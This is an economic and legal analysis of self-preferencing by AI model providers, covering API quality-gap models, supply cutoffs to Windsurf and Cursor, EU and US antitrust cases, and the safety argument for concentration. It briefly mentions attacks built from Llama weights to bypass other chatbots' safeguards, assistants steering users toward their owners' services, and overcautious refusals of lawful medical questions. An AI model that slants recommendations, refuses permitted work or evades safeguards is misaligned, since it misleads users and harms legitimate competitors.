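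An assessor can estimate whether such a tactic would pay. The health startup spends $30,000 a month on its model. Suppose half of that is profit for the provider, which also sells a medical app that earns $1 per patient a month. If the provider slows the API and 10,000 of the startup's 200,000 patients leave, 4,000 of them for the provider's app, the provider gains $4,000 a month and loses 5% of its $15,000 API profit, or $750. But if the startup switches to another model, which takes it two weeks, the provider loses the whole $15,000, so the slowdown pays only if the startup can't easily leave.

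*A Primer on Foreclosure* (Rey and Tirole, 2007) gives a different reason to exclude rivals. Suppose a drug-interaction feature would earn $12 million for a health app if no other app had it. After selling the feature to one app for that sum, the provider would gain by selling it to a second. The first app expects this and wouldn't be reassured by a promise not to sell again, so it refuses to pay $12 million. If competition would leave each app with $4 million from the feature, the provider can collect only $8 million in total. It can get the full $12 million monopoly profit by putting the feature in its own app and refusing to sell it to anyone else.

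A public price that applies to everyone would make the promise more believable, so the problem is worst where contracts are private. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* mentions the company typically uses custom contracts with large partners.

### A model of the gap in service quality

Besanson (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, combines several of these forces in one model. A single provider sells API access to a group of identical rivals and also runs its own app. It first sets the API price and the quality of service that each app will get, including speed, reliability, limits on the length of text, and access to features. The rivals then decide whether to enter. Those that enter invest in their apps and set their prices, and consumers choose among all the apps. The gap between the provider's own quality and its rivals' is

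Δq = (1/γ) { α·m·s_U[(1 − s_U) + s] − pρη/q_i }

where

- Δq is the quality the provider gives its own app minus the quality it gives a rival's, each on a scale from 0 to 1;
- γ is how steeply the provider's costs rise with quality;
- α is the share of an app's quality that comes from the model service, not from the app maker's own work;
- m is the provider's margin on its own app;
- s_U is the share of consumers who use the provider's app, and s is each rival's share;
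- p is the price a rival pays for API access;
- ρ is the probability that a rival enters the market;
- η is how strongly that probability responds to quality (at 0.5, a 10% drop in quality lowers it by about 5%);
- q_i is the quality a rival gets.

The first term in the braces is the provider's gain in the app market, which comes partly from improving its own app and partly from users who leave a rival after its service gets worse. The last term is the API revenue the provider could lose when poor service discourages rivals.

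Since q_i is itself one of the provider's choices, an assessor has to solve for it before using the formula. Besanson's conditions for maximum profit give the two quality levels:

q_U = α·m·s_U(1 − s_U)/γ

γ·q_i² + α·m·s_U·s·q_i = pρη

Take α = 0.8, s_U = 0.4, s = 0.05 and γ = 1. In this model, an app with 40% of consumers earns a margin of 1/(1 − 0.4), so m = 5/3. The provider's own quality is then 0.8 × 5/3 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.32. The rivals' quality depends on pρη:

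| pρη | Provider's own quality | Rivals' quality | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0375 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| 0.0750 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| 0.1125 | 0.32 | 0.32 | About zero |

The first row uses Besanson's baseline values, 0.15 for p and 0.5 for both ρ and η. When the API revenue at stake is three times as large, the provider no longer gains by giving rivals worse service. The calculation holds market shares fixed, but in practice better service would also win rivals more users.

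Most of the gap in the first row arises because the provider keeps the whole margin on its own app and so has more reason to invest in it. If the provider gained nothing from users who left rival apps, the rivals' quality would rise only from 0.18 to 0.19, and a gap of 0.13 would remain. A measured difference in speed or reliability is therefore weak evidence that the provider means to hurt rivals, although it still puts them at a disadvantage.

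Competition between model providers has two opposite effects on a provider's gain from favoring its own products. It lowers p, and Korinek and Vipra found that the leading labs' API prices barely covered their running costs, so losing a customer might cost a provider little. But it also gives customers other providers to switch to, which raises η. Besanson's model has only one provider and uses η for both rivals that close and rivals that switch models, so it doesn't show which effect is larger.

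Besanson suggests measuring the gap by sending identical requests through the provider's own product and its API at the same time of day, across regions and price tiers, for several months. The comparison will never be exact, because the provider's own product may store common answers or use tools that the API lacks. As of April 2026, nobody had published systematic measurements of this kind.

An extension of the model covers assistants that choose among services. It predicts more bias toward the provider's own services when those services have high margins and users can't easily observe the choice. The second condition is realistic, since most participants in Zhang and colleagues' small study didn't notice when a model had swapped one company's service for another's. Besanson also models tiered access, where a provider offers a more capable model only to selected customers, sometimes for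 safety reasons.

### The company rankings do not follow from the formula

Besanson uses the model to rank companies by their incentive to discriminate, and reports gaps of 0.27 for Google, 0.20 for OpenAI and about 0.02 for Anthropic's consumer business. Besanson describes these figures as a rough comparison of risks, not estimates, but also claims that readers can in principle reproduce them by putting the listed inputs into the formula.

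The Google figure fails this test. With its inputs of α = 0.80, m = 0.40 and γ = 1, the quality of Google's own service is 0.32 × s_U(1 − s_U). The product s_U(1 − s_U) peaks at 0.25, when Google has half the market, so Google's own quality can't exceed 0.08. The gap between Google's quality and its rivals' can't exceed 0.08 either, because rivals' quality can't be negative. With the baseline values for API revenue, rivals would get a quality of about 0.19, which is higher than Google's own.

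The likely cause is a mismatch of units. In the model, m equals 1/(1 − s_U), so it can never be less than 1. The value of 0.40 appears to be a profit margin as a share of revenue, taken from Google's accounts. OpenAI's inputs have the same problem and limit its own quality to 0.09. Besanson lists no margin for Anthropic, so nobody can check its figure. The rankings also depend heavily on a score for how many products and channels each company owns, which isn't in the formula.

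Besanson assumes the same gaps in estimating that discrimination causes $35 billion to $95 billion of harm a year, so an assessor shouldn't rely on that estimate either. These errors don't invalidate the mechanism, and an assessor can still use it to decide what evidence to collect on a provider, starting with the margin on its own app, its API revenue from competitors, and how easily those competitors could leave.

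### Open early, closed late

A provider's incentives can change after its customers have built products on its API. In a two-period version of Besanson's model, the provider first attracts rivals by serving them as well as it serves itself. Once switching has become expensive, it worsens their service as far as it can without losing them. Besanson and Celani's companion essay, also called *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026), notes that policy discussions often describe this pattern as "open early / closed late."

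The cost of switching limits how much the provider can worsen a customer's service. If the health startup would earn as much with another model and needs $20,000 to move, it will leave once the worse service costs it more than $20,000. A hospital company that has spent $2 million connecting a model to its patient records might stay until its losses reach $2 million. Developers who expect worse service may also decide not to build on the API, which costs the provider future revenue.

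Real cases are hard to recognize. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in 2026, developers complained that Opus 4.6 had become worse, and some suspected that Anthropic had moved computing power to newer models. Anthropic denied doing so deliberately. Besanson points out that a shortage of computing capacity or a change in users' requests could produce the same complaints. An assessor would need regular measurements from before and after the suspected change, for both Anthropic's own products and its API customers.

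### Better adaptation or a choice of models

A company that uses only its own model in its own app may make the app better or worse for users. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this trade-off over two periods. An app maker first adapts an established provider's model to its product, and later it can switch to a newcomer's. The app maker pays its provider a fee for each unit of use, which reduces its return on adapting the model. Experience with the established model makes that model cheaper to adapt further.

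If the provider and the app maker merge, the fee between them disappears and the merged company puts more work into adaptation. But in the main version of the analysis, it must keep using its own model, even if the newcomer's would be cheaper to adapt. The newcomer benefits from the tools and technical information the established provider has made public.

The result depends on how much the app maker learns from experience, which Xu and colleagues call k. With the parameter values used in several of their charts, the merged company's product has a quality of 6.3 in the first period, and an independent app maker's has 3.1. In the second period, the independent app maker switches to the newcomer and reaches 14.1. At k = 0.1, the merged company reaches only 10.2, and users' total benefit over both periods is 71 instead of 104. At k = 0.18, it reaches 13.3, and users' total benefit is 108, slightly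 more than without the merger.

Users lose less if the merged company can still use a rival's model for some of its work, because it will do so when that is more profitable. An assessor can estimate k by giving teams different amounts of practice with one model, then comparing how much work each team needs to adapt that model and a rival's to a new task. A company that claims its app works best with its own model should be able to produce this kind of evidence.

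### Windsurf, Cursor and Microsoft

When Anthropic refused to supply Windsurf in 2025, OpenAI was reportedly about to buy the company. OpenAI could have moved Windsurf's users to its own models and learned from how programmers used Claude. Anthropic would probably have lost much of the revenue from Windsurf soon anyway, so the refusal cost it little. A wish to protect Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding tool, explains the refusal less well, because Claude Code also competed with Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Replit, and Anthropic continued to supply all three. As of April 2026, Besanson knew of no public evidence that Anthropic gave Claude Code better service than it gave those competitors.

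OpenAI faced a similar decision after SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on August 14, 2026 (Cursor, 2026). On August 28, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor on November 12 and would not provide its forthcoming Astra model. It said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms, "based on our experience with Elon Musk's companies violating contracts." In one example, Musk admitted under oath that xAI had broken OpenAI's terms of service, reportedly by using OpenAI's models to train its own. If a customer can copy a model's abilities, selling to that customer may cost more than it earns. But OpenAI also had an ordinary commercial reason to weaken Cursor, because it sells its own coding tool, Codex.

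A cutoff might not have weakened Cursor much, because many of the programmers who used OpenAI's models in Cursor could have switched to Claude or Grok. Constantin pointed out in August that Cursor already offered Grok 4.5 on every plan. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 宣布将断供 Cursor 后，Anthropic 称继续增加算力支持 Cursor* (2026), a Chinese news report, an Anthropic cofounder promised to keep adding computing capacity for Cursor and looked forward to working with SpaceX.

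OpenAI extended the November deadline and announced a new agreement on December 2. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* that the tool, which SpaceX has renamed Grok Build, now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. The agreement also strengthens protections on the use of OpenAI's models and their outputs. The public record is consistent with two explanations: OpenAI may have obtained the safeguards it wanted, or it may have decided that the lost sales weren't worth it.

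Ramzanali and Wheeler warned in May that xAI and Cursor would have an incentive to favor each other under one owner. SpaceX could have removed competitors' models from the tool but has kept them. It could still favor Grok through the default setting, the price or the automatic choice of model, and the tool's new name already advertises Grok. An assessor could compare how often Grok Build and an independent coding tool select Grok for the same tasks.

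Although Microsoft was a major investor in OpenAI, it announced Claude for Copilot Studio, its tool for building agents, in September 2025. In March 2026 it let customers select Claude in parts of Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in its office software. Besanson attributes the change to competition and regulatory scrutiny. Microsoft did need to improve Copilot's sales. Copilot's share of paying AI users fell from 18.8% in July 2025 to 11.5% in January 2026, and Microsoft had sold only 15 million Copilot seats, compared with 450 million paid commercial seats for its office software. A better model could help Microsoft sell more, even if another company made it. Microsoft also invested up to $5 billion in Anthropic, so it may benefit from Claude's success in other ways.

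Anthropic and OpenAI each refused to supply a customer that a competing model developer was about to own or had just bought, while Microsoft and SpaceX gained from offering several good models in an application they owned. Three cases can't establish a rule, but in these cases ownership of the customer explains the refusals better than competition between apps does. Microsoft gave customers a choice of model, but it still decides which assistant is built into Word and Excel.

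### When a provider gains by imposing behavior

The one-monopoly-profit argument also applies to model behavior. If patients would pay more for an app that gives definite answers about medicines, a provider that allows such answers can charge the startup more. A provider that forbids them gives up this money, so a profit-seeking provider would do so only if it expected the rule to save or earn it money in some other way.

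The rule may reduce the risk of lawsuits and scandals. Suppose the startup would pay an extra $5,000 a month for permission to give definite answers. If the provider estimates a one-in-10,000 chance each month of a $20 million lawsuit, its expected monthly cost is $2,000, and it should agree. But if the same case would also cost it $100 million in lost sales of other products, the expected cost rises to $12,000, and it should refuse. A company with a famous search engine or phone has more such sales to lose than one that sells only a model. Vertical integration might therefore make a provider stricter with other firms' apps, even if it doesn't want to exclude them. OpenAI gave a related reason when it withheld Astra from Cursor, citing "a new level of accountability" for how customers use the model.

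Offering variants of a model also costs money. A setting that developers can change in the system prompt is cheap once the provider has trained the model to follow it, but a separately trained model needs its own safety tests and updates. If a less cautious medical model costs $2 million a year to maintain, the provider won't build it for one startup that pays an extra $60,000 a year. It might build it for 200 such customers, who would pay $12 million a year. Small groups with unusual needs are therefore the most likely to get behavior designed for other customers, even from a provider that has no views on how they should use AI.

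Governments can change a provider's incentives. Anthropic gave up its Pentagon business to keep its two prohibitions, but another provider might have changed its terms. A provider might also adjust its model's political answers to please a government that buys from it or regulates it, and customers in other countries could then get those answers too.

An owner may also value influence more than profit, and might accept lower sales so that a model spreads certain political views. A calculation of lost revenue wouldn't reveal that motive. The assessor would need internal documents or tests of the model's behavior before and after the owner intervened. Grok 4's searches for Musk's opinions aren't enough to establish the motive, because xAI described the behavior as unintended.

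The risk of losing customers is the main commercial restraint on providers. If the startup can find another model that gives definite answers, the provider loses a customer and its rule changes little for patients. The restraint is weaker when every provider fears the same lawsuits, because they may all adopt similar rules without coordinating, which would leave the startup with no alternative.

A provider's rules on how its model behaves can also exclude rivals. OpenAI can set system rules differently for different products, and it has acquired apps in health and finance. If a provider let its own health app give definite answers but prohibited a startup's app from doing so, patients might reasonably prefer the provider's app. An assessor can test for this by asking both apps the same questions and checking which customers the provider has exempted from the rule. Fear of lawsuits alone would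 not explain the difference well, since the provider would be at least as exposed to liability for a wrong answer from its own app. To justify the difference, the provider would have to show that its app had safeguards that the startup's app lacked.

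## What the self-preferencing cases prove and where they stop

A company can gain by favoring its own products without breaking the law. Supermarkets put their own brands at eye level, and no authority objects. The authorities that acted against Google and Meta had to prove more than this, and the additional proof required differed from case to case. An assessor can reuse the proof from one of these cases only where AI behavior raises the same question.

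### Google Shopping

On June 27, 2017, the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for favoring its own price-comparison service in its search results. Price-comparison services list what different shops charge for a product and earn money when people click through to a shop. They need a steady flow of visitors, many of whom start at a search engine.

The Commission first established that Google dominated general search, with more than 90% of the market in most European countries. It then described how Google's algorithms demoted rival comparison services, so that even the highest-ranked rival appeared, on average, on page four of the results. At the same time, Google exempted its own service from those algorithms and placed it at or near the top of the first page, in a box with pictures and prices.

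The Commission also had to show that a result's position affected how many clicks it received. On desktop computers, the ten results on the first page received about 95% of all clicks, while the top result on the second page received about 1%. When the same result moved from first place to third, it lost about half its clicks, so quality alone could not explain why people clicked on the first result. After particular demotions, some rivals suddenly lost 85% of their traffic from Google in the UK and up to 92% in Germany. Visits to Google's own service grew 45-fold in the UK and 35-fold in Germany over the years of the abuse.

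The EU's Court of Justice rejected Google's last appeal on September 10, 2024. Google had argued that the Commission was in effect demanding access to the best space on its page and should therefore have met the strict *Bronner* test. The court disagreed because rivals already had access to Google's results and were complaining about the terms of that access. But the court did not make self-preferencing by dominant companies unlawful in general. Its legality depends on the circumstances, and three counted against Google. Comparison services needed large amounts of traffic to work well, users looked mainly at the first few results, and rivals could not effectively replace the visitors they got from Google.

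The same chain of proof could apply to an AI assistant that recommends products. Suppose a startup's health app gains 1,000 patients a month, 300 of them through recommendations by Google's assistant. The assistant then starts recommending a Google health app to patients who ask for one, and the 300 falls to 60. An authority would have to show that Google was dominant in a relevant market, that the assistant treated the two apps differently, that patients tend to follow its recommendations, and that the startup couldn't replace the 240 lost patients elsewhere. Tests like VIBench can help show the difference in treatment, but the other points require market data. The startup would still gain 760 patients a month, so the case would be much weaker than that of a website that had lost 85% of its Google traffic.

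This proof does not depend on the quality of the medical advice. If both apps gave patients the same overcautious answer about ibuprofen, the Commission could win its case and patients would still get that answer.

These cases also take a long time. The Commission opened its investigation in 2010, and the parties are still arguing about whether Google has stopped. Law360's *Google Says Shopping Search Remedy Ended Antitrust Abuse* reports that Google told a tribunal in June 2026 that it had ended the abuse. A Stockholm court found otherwise in July and awarded damages to Klarna Technologies, according to PPC Land's *Google faces cease and desist orders on nine services*.

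### The July 2026 decision on Google Search

The DMA makes this kind of case easier to prove. It applies to "gatekeepers," large platforms that the Commission designates in advance, and forbids them from ranking their own services more favorably than similar services from other companies. On July 23, 2026, the Commission found that Google Search had been breaking this rule since March 7, 2024. The European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026) reports fines of €460 million for search and €430 million for restrictions on app developers in Google's store.

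The European Commission's full decision, *Case DMA.100193* (2026), found that Google had favored its own services not only for shopping but also for flights, trains, lodging, local places, translation, sports results and games. The total is nine if Google Maps is counted separately.

For each service, the Commission asked whether it was distinct from Google's search engine, whether similar services from other companies also appeared in the results, and whether Google treated its own service better. PPC Land explains that better treatment could mean a higher position, more frequent appearances, more information, or more ways for users to interact with the service.

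Google's search results favored its own services. In hotel searches, Google's lodging unit displayed a map that users could drag and zoom, a calendar, a guest selector, filters, and up to four offers. Rival hotel sites had no link to an interactive map of their own anywhere on the page. Google's shopping unit led to a page with prices, ratings, shipping costs and return policies, and Google gave its products a tab at the top of the results that no individual rival could get. A search for "play solitaire" returned a playable game that Google had programmed.

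Some rivals could become more visible by supplying data to Google's units. The Commission did not accept this as equal treatment, because rivals had to become suppliers to Google's service to be seen.

Google mainly argued that these units were simply search results. The DMA allows a search result to take any format, including a direct answer, and Google said that helping people compare offers is part of what a search engine does. The Commission agreed about the format but judged the units by their function, reasoning that a unit that lets people filter competing offers and start a purchase does more than find information. It also said that a search engine must, in principle, search all websites, whereas Google had drawn its sports results mostly from data licensed from selected companies.

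Google also argued that services are "similar" only if users treat them as alternatives, and that the Commission had no evidence of harm. The Commission answered that services are similar if they have similar tasks and functions, and that it did not have to prove harm. An authority can therefore win a ranking case under the DMA without the kind of click and traffic figures used in *Google Shopping*. For the same reason, the July decision is good evidence that Google gave its own services more prominence, but it provides little evidence of how many customers rivals lost.

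The fine was about 0.13% of Google's worldwide annual revenue, though the law allowed up to 10%. The Commission set it at that level partly because this was one of the first decisions under the DMA. The threat of further penalties is more serious. Google had 60 days to comply, until about September 21, after which the Commission could charge it up to 5% of its average daily revenue for each day of delay. Based on Google's 2025 revenue, that would be about €49 million a day.

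Google changed its European search results on September 8. *Google made EU search worse, and announced it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that one specialized search engine now appears at the top, followed by two more with fewer details, then a carousel of hotels, airlines and restaurants without features such as real-time prices. Google's algorithm still decides the order. A Google official called the change the biggest drop in quality in the search engine's history, but every figure behind that claim comes from Google. An independent comparison of how quickly people find a suitable hotel on the old and new pages would be better evidence.

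The dispute over the design long predates the fine. In September 2025 Google's parent company, Alphabet (2025), complained that after more than 40 submissions on ways to comply, it still could not agree with the Commission on how its results should look. Industry groups welcomed the July decision but said in CER's *Joint Industry Statement* (2026) that it left open how compliance would work in practice. Google's September appeal concerned two other DMA orders, on sharing search data and opening Android (Euronews, *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'*, 2026).

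The July decision does not cover AI Mode or AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that Google shows above its results. Google has proposed ways to apply the decision's principles to both and is still discussing them with the Commission.

### WhatsApp and the rival assistants

Companies exchange messages with WhatsApp users through Meta's WhatsApp for Business API. Schrepel (2026), in *The price of an open door (WhatsApp AI assistants, AT.41034)*, traces the dispute through the Commission's full decision. Meta opened the API to businesses of all sizes in May 2022. The assistant Luzia arrived in April 2023, Microsoft's Copilot in autumn 2024, ChatGPT in December 2024 and Perplexity in April 2025. From November 2024, these companies paid nothing for their assistants' replies to users' questions.

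On October 15, 2025, Meta changed its terms to ban general-purpose AI assistants from the interface. The ban took effect immediately for new providers and on January 15, 2026 for existing ones. Meta's own assistant, Meta AI, stayed on WhatsApp.

The Italian competition authority acted first, imposing temporary measures in December 2025. That month the Commission opened an investigation covering the rest of the European Economic Area, and in February 2026 it warned Meta that it might also impose a temporary order. On March 4, Meta lifted the ban but began charging for each message. The price ranged from €0.0490 to €0.1323 depending on the country, according to Schrepel. A user who received 100 replies a month would cost a rival between €4.90 and €13.23, which few free assistants could afford. Chan (2026) reports in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* that the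 Commission's competition chief, Teresa Ribera, called the fee "not economically sustainable for competitors." In May, Meta offered one month of free access while the two sides negotiated.

On June 9, the Commission ordered Meta to restore the terms that applied before the ban, including free replies, within five working days. The order lasts until the investigation ends or June 2029, whichever comes first. It is an interim measure, which the Commission can impose when a company appears at first sight to be breaking competition law and waiting for a final decision could cause serious and irreparable harm. The Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) argues that newcomers to the assistant market can still challenge large companies.

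Such orders are rare. The Commission last imposed interim measures in 2019, on the chip maker Broadcom, though its June announcement mistakenly gives the year as 2009. HSF Kramer's *A first in 20 years EU Commission imposes interim measures on Broadcom* (2019) dates the order to October 16, 2019, and Digital TV News' *EU imposes interim measures on Broadcom in TV chipset market* (2019) reprinted the Commission's release the same day. The Commission issued an earlier order, against the data company IMS Health, in 2001 under older rules.

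The Commission published its full WhatsApp decision on October 20, 2026. MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* lists three arguments from Meta that the Commission rejected: that rivals did not need WhatsApp, that the assistants put too much strain on Meta's technical systems, and that the fee had restored real access. In an earlier statement quoted in Total Telecom's *Let third party AI assistants access WhatsApp, EU tells Meta*, Meta pointed out that people can also reach assistants through app stores, websites and their devices.

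Meta's point about other routes has some merit. People can open ChatGPT in its own app or a browser, so it doesn't obviously need WhatsApp to survive in Europe. A small assistant like Luzia, which started on WhatsApp before the better-known assistants arrived, may depend on it much more. Meta also complained that the order lets OpenAI and other very large companies use a paid product for free, and said it would appeal.

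### A case about access

In *Google Shopping*, rivals stayed in the search results but were hard to find. Meta instead removed rival assistants from WhatsApp, and then charged a price that the Commission considered equivalent to keeping them out. The Commission therefore needed no evidence about prominence or clicks. It had to make a prima facie case that Meta was dominant in consumer messaging, that it had shut rivals out of an interface built for other companies, and that this could weaken competition between assistants.

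PPC Land's *EU pushes Meta toward interim measures over WhatsApp AI lockout* explains that the Commission used the EU's general ban on abuse of a dominant position. The DMA's ranking rule would have been a poor fit, even though other parts of that law cover WhatsApp.

The Commission avoided the strict *Bronner* test by relying on the Android Auto judgment. It held that access "does not need to be indispensable" and that Meta could not argue that sharing would discourage investment, because it had chosen to open WhatsApp. Schrepel examined 676 Commission decisions and found no other that cites Android Auto. He also found no earlier order of this type that set the price of access at zero.

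The order is therefore a fairly fragile precedent. Its findings are provisional, and judges have not yet ruled on its use of the new test. Steptoe's *Must Meta open WhatsApp to competing AI assistants* reports that a court suspended the IMS Health order within a few months because it had serious doubts about the legal reasoning and thought the harm could be repaired. Steptoe expected the final WhatsApp case to depend on whether access is indispensable. The Commission's published reasoning rejects that view, but the EU courts may have to settle it.

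If the reasoning survives, it could also apply to a dominant model provider that opened its API to thousands of developers and then banned those that compete with it. OpenAI and Anthropic could probably answer that they are not dominant, given how many good models are available. The reasoning might also make companies more cautious about opening a platform, since closing it later becomes harder.

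The order does not affect Meta AI's answers. A WhatsApp user in Madrid can ask ChatGPT instead, and OpenAI's choices then shape the answer.

### American law

In the United States, a company may generally favor its own products. Even a monopolist breaks the law only if it gains or keeps its monopoly through conduct that harms competition, not just individual rivals.

The United States differs most clearly from Europe in its treatment of Google's search results. In January 2013, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces federal competition law, closed an investigation into much the same conduct that the European Commission later punished. It concluded that Google could plausibly justify the changes to its results as improvements to search, even if they hurt some competitors. A group of states later accused Google of making specialized services, such as travel and restaurant sites, less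 visible. In 2023, Judge Amit Mehta rejected that part of their case before trial because the states had not shown harm to competition in the markets they had defined. The case that Google lost in 2024 concerned contracts that made its search engine the default on phones and browsers, and the court's remedy deals mainly with distribution and data.

Congress considered a rule closer to Europe's. The American Innovation and Choice Online Act would have barred the largest platforms from favoring their own products in ways that materially harm competition. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it 16 to 6 in January 2022, but the full Senate never voted on it.

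The FTC's lawsuit against Amazon is the most important pending American case on the subject, although self-preferencing is only a small part of it. The FTC and a group of states sued in September 2023, accusing Amazon of punishing sellers who offer lower prices elsewhere and of effectively requiring sellers to use its warehouses and delivery service for their products to qualify for Prime. They also allege that Amazon's search results favor its own products over ones that Amazon knows are better. They present this practice mainly as a sign of monopoly power, an example of how Amazon can make its shop worse without losing customers.

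Judge John Chun let most of the FTC's case against Amazon go forward in 2024 and scheduled a trial without a jury for February 2027. He ruled that the alleged conduct, if proven, could break the law. He did not decide whether Amazon's search results are biased or whether such bias would be illegal on its own. The FTC might win entirely on its claims about how Amazon treats sellers' prices and deliveries, so an assessor should check which claims succeed before applying the case to AI recommendations.

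The Amazon case suggests that internal documents would be useful evidence against a model provider in the United States. If they showed that the company knew its assistant was recommending an inferior product, they would help to show both the bias and the company's power to get away with it. Tests of the model's answers could reveal the bias, but not what the company knew.

### When an assistant's answer counts as ranking

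The DMA's definition of ranking includes the relative prominence given to goods or services offered through a virtual assistant, "irrespective of whether only one result is presented or communicated." The DMA defines a virtual assistant as software that handles requests and uses them to give access to other services or to control connected devices. An assistant that answers a request for a hotel by naming a single booking site can therefore be ranking, even though it never shows a list.

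The rule applies only to services that the Commission has listed in a gatekeeper's designation. Google's 2023 designation lists eight, among them Search, Android, Chrome and YouTube, but no virtual assistant. The Commission can argue that a recommendation in AI Mode is part of Google Search, but it might have to designate Gemini as a virtual assistant before it could apply the rule to the same recommendation in the separate Gemini app.

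The July decision could affect AI Mode in two ways. The Commission treated Google's translation box and games as separate services because they let people do things other than search the internet. AI Mode can also translate and write, so the Commission might treat it as a separate service too, and require Google to give rival AI services similar prominence on the results page. Alternatively, it might examine AI Mode's answers and require Google to treat rival hotel or shopping sites in them as favorably as its own. Only the second approach would change what the AI tells people, and only about products and services.

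Neither outcome is certain. PPC Land reports that in a surgeon's lawsuit over an AI Overview, a Frankfurt court interpreted "separate product" narrowly and acknowledged that it is unsettled whether such summaries fall within the definition of a search engine.

The DMA has no category for generative AI or foundation models. The law required the Commission to review it by May 2026, including whether the list of covered services needed changing. Adding a category would require the European Parliament and the member states' governments to amend the law. Meanwhile, the Commission has applied the existing categories where they overlap with AI. It has ordered Google to open Android functions to rival assistants, and its *Alphabet specification proceedings sharing Google Search data* allows AI chatbots with search functions to receive data from Google Search.

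These measures help rival AI companies reach users or improve their products. The DMA is harder to apply to a model that other firms rent through an API. When a coding agent picks Google Cloud for a startup's project, as Gemini models often did in VIBench, the choice resembles a ranking of cloud services. But the agent may run inside another company's product, outside any service the Commission has designated.

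### Three acts by one assistant

Suppose the assistant built into a patient's phone recommends its parent company's health app over the startup's, refuses to say what dose of a painkiller is lethal, and consistently describes one political party's health policy more favorably than the other's.

| Act | DMA ranking rule | EU ban on abuse of dominance | US monopolization law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends its owner's app | Applies if the assistant is, or is part of, a designated service | May apply if the owner is dominant and the favoritism can shut out rivals | Applies only with monopoly power and proof of harm to competition |
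| Refuses a lawful topic | Does not apply | Untested, unless the owner holds rivals to a stricter rule than itself | Does not apply to the refusal alone |
| Gives a political slant | Does not apply | No obvious claim | Does not apply to the slant alone |

The recommendation is the easiest of the three to challenge. Under the DMA, the Commission would compare how prominently the assistant presents the two apps and would not have to count the patients the startup lost. The owner could reply that its app is better, so the test should include questions where independent pharmacists preferred the startup's answers. If the assistant still recommended the owner's app for those questions, quality would be a poor explanation.

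The refusal favors no product. It may hurt a hospice nurse who needs the information, but it may also hurt the assistant's owner by giving the nurse a reason to use something else. The owner would favor its own product if its health app answered the question while its app store forbade the startup's app from answering it. The DMA separately requires gatekeepers to give apps access to their app stores on fair and non-discriminatory terms, and the difference between the two apps would be evidence of discrimination. But the owner could comply by making both apps refuse, which would not help the nurse.

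In EU competition law, the ban on dominant companies imposing unfair trading conditions comes closest to covering the refusal itself. A startup might argue that a dominant provider had forced it to accept an unreasonable rule about medical answers. None of the self-preferencing cases tests that argument. The startup would also have to prove that the provider was dominant in supplying models, which would be difficult while it can switch to another provider's model with two weeks' work.

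Political slant is even further from anything the authorities have proved. The DMA's rule against self-preferencing covers the ranking of services and products, not opinions on subjects such as health policy. If Grok recommended X over other social networks for reading news, that could be a ranking question because X is its owner's service, but if it praised a politician whom its owner supports, there would be no rival service to compare.

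An American authority that tried to correct the slant would also face a constitutional problem. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court reasoned that a government may not make a private platform change its mix of posts just to achieve a better political balance. Courts have not settled whether an AI model's answers get the same protection. A false advertising claim would be easier to bring. If the phone maker had promoted its assistant as politically neutral, an authority could test whether that was true without deciding what the assistant ought to say.

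## When central control makes AI safer and when it does not

A remedy that gives users more choice of AI provider also makes more companies responsible for safety. If the health startup can choose among models from ten companies, its patients depend on how careful its chosen company is, and the public depends on all ten to stop criminals from using their models' dangerous abilities. Some people therefore argue that a few large, integrated providers should set the safety rules for everyone, even if this leaves them with more power than competition authorities would like.

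### What a single provider can do better

A provider that serves many products can notice misuse that no single developer would see. Suppose someone planning a poisoning splits their questions among a gardening app, a chemistry tutor and a health app. Each developer sees only a question that looks harmless. If all three apps use the same model, its provider may be able to connect the requests, especially if the person signs in to the apps with an account the provider runs. Three separate providers would have to share their users' data to find the same pattern.

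A single provider also needs to correct a fault only once, whereas ten providers would each have to find and fix it in their own models. Larger providers can more easily afford expert staff. A safety team that costs $25 million a year takes 0.5% of revenue at a provider that earns $5 billion, but 5% at one that earns $500 million.

Vipra and Korinek (2023) write in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* that a few developers are easier to monitor than many. They also describe how one company's choices can weaken another's protections. For example, researchers used the published weights of Meta's Llama to design attacks that bypassed the safety restrictions of ChatGPT, Bard and Claude.

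The market may not reward a provider for all this work. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyzes one provider that sells a model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice. The cost of such errors falls as the provider or the firms collect more safety data, in proportion to 1/n^β, where n is the effective amount of data and β measures how easily the model learns. If β is 0.5, four times as much data halves the cost.

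The provider's data improves every firm's product, but the provider collects only part of the benefit through its fees, so it may invest too little. Competing firms generally invest more than would maximize the industry's profit, because a safer product wins customers from rivals. If the provider bought all the firms, it would keep more of the benefit from its own safety work, but the firms would no longer face pressure from competing with each other. Tsoy's analysis covers everyday errors but not catastrophes, for which the argument for central control relies more on the danger of a race.

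### The race to be first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. When μ is large, capability affects who wins much more than reducing safety does.

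Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth se, so the team gains εse/μ. But it would have won with probability 1/n anyway, and in that case it now bears an extra risk of ε, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost are equal when

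s = μ/(en)

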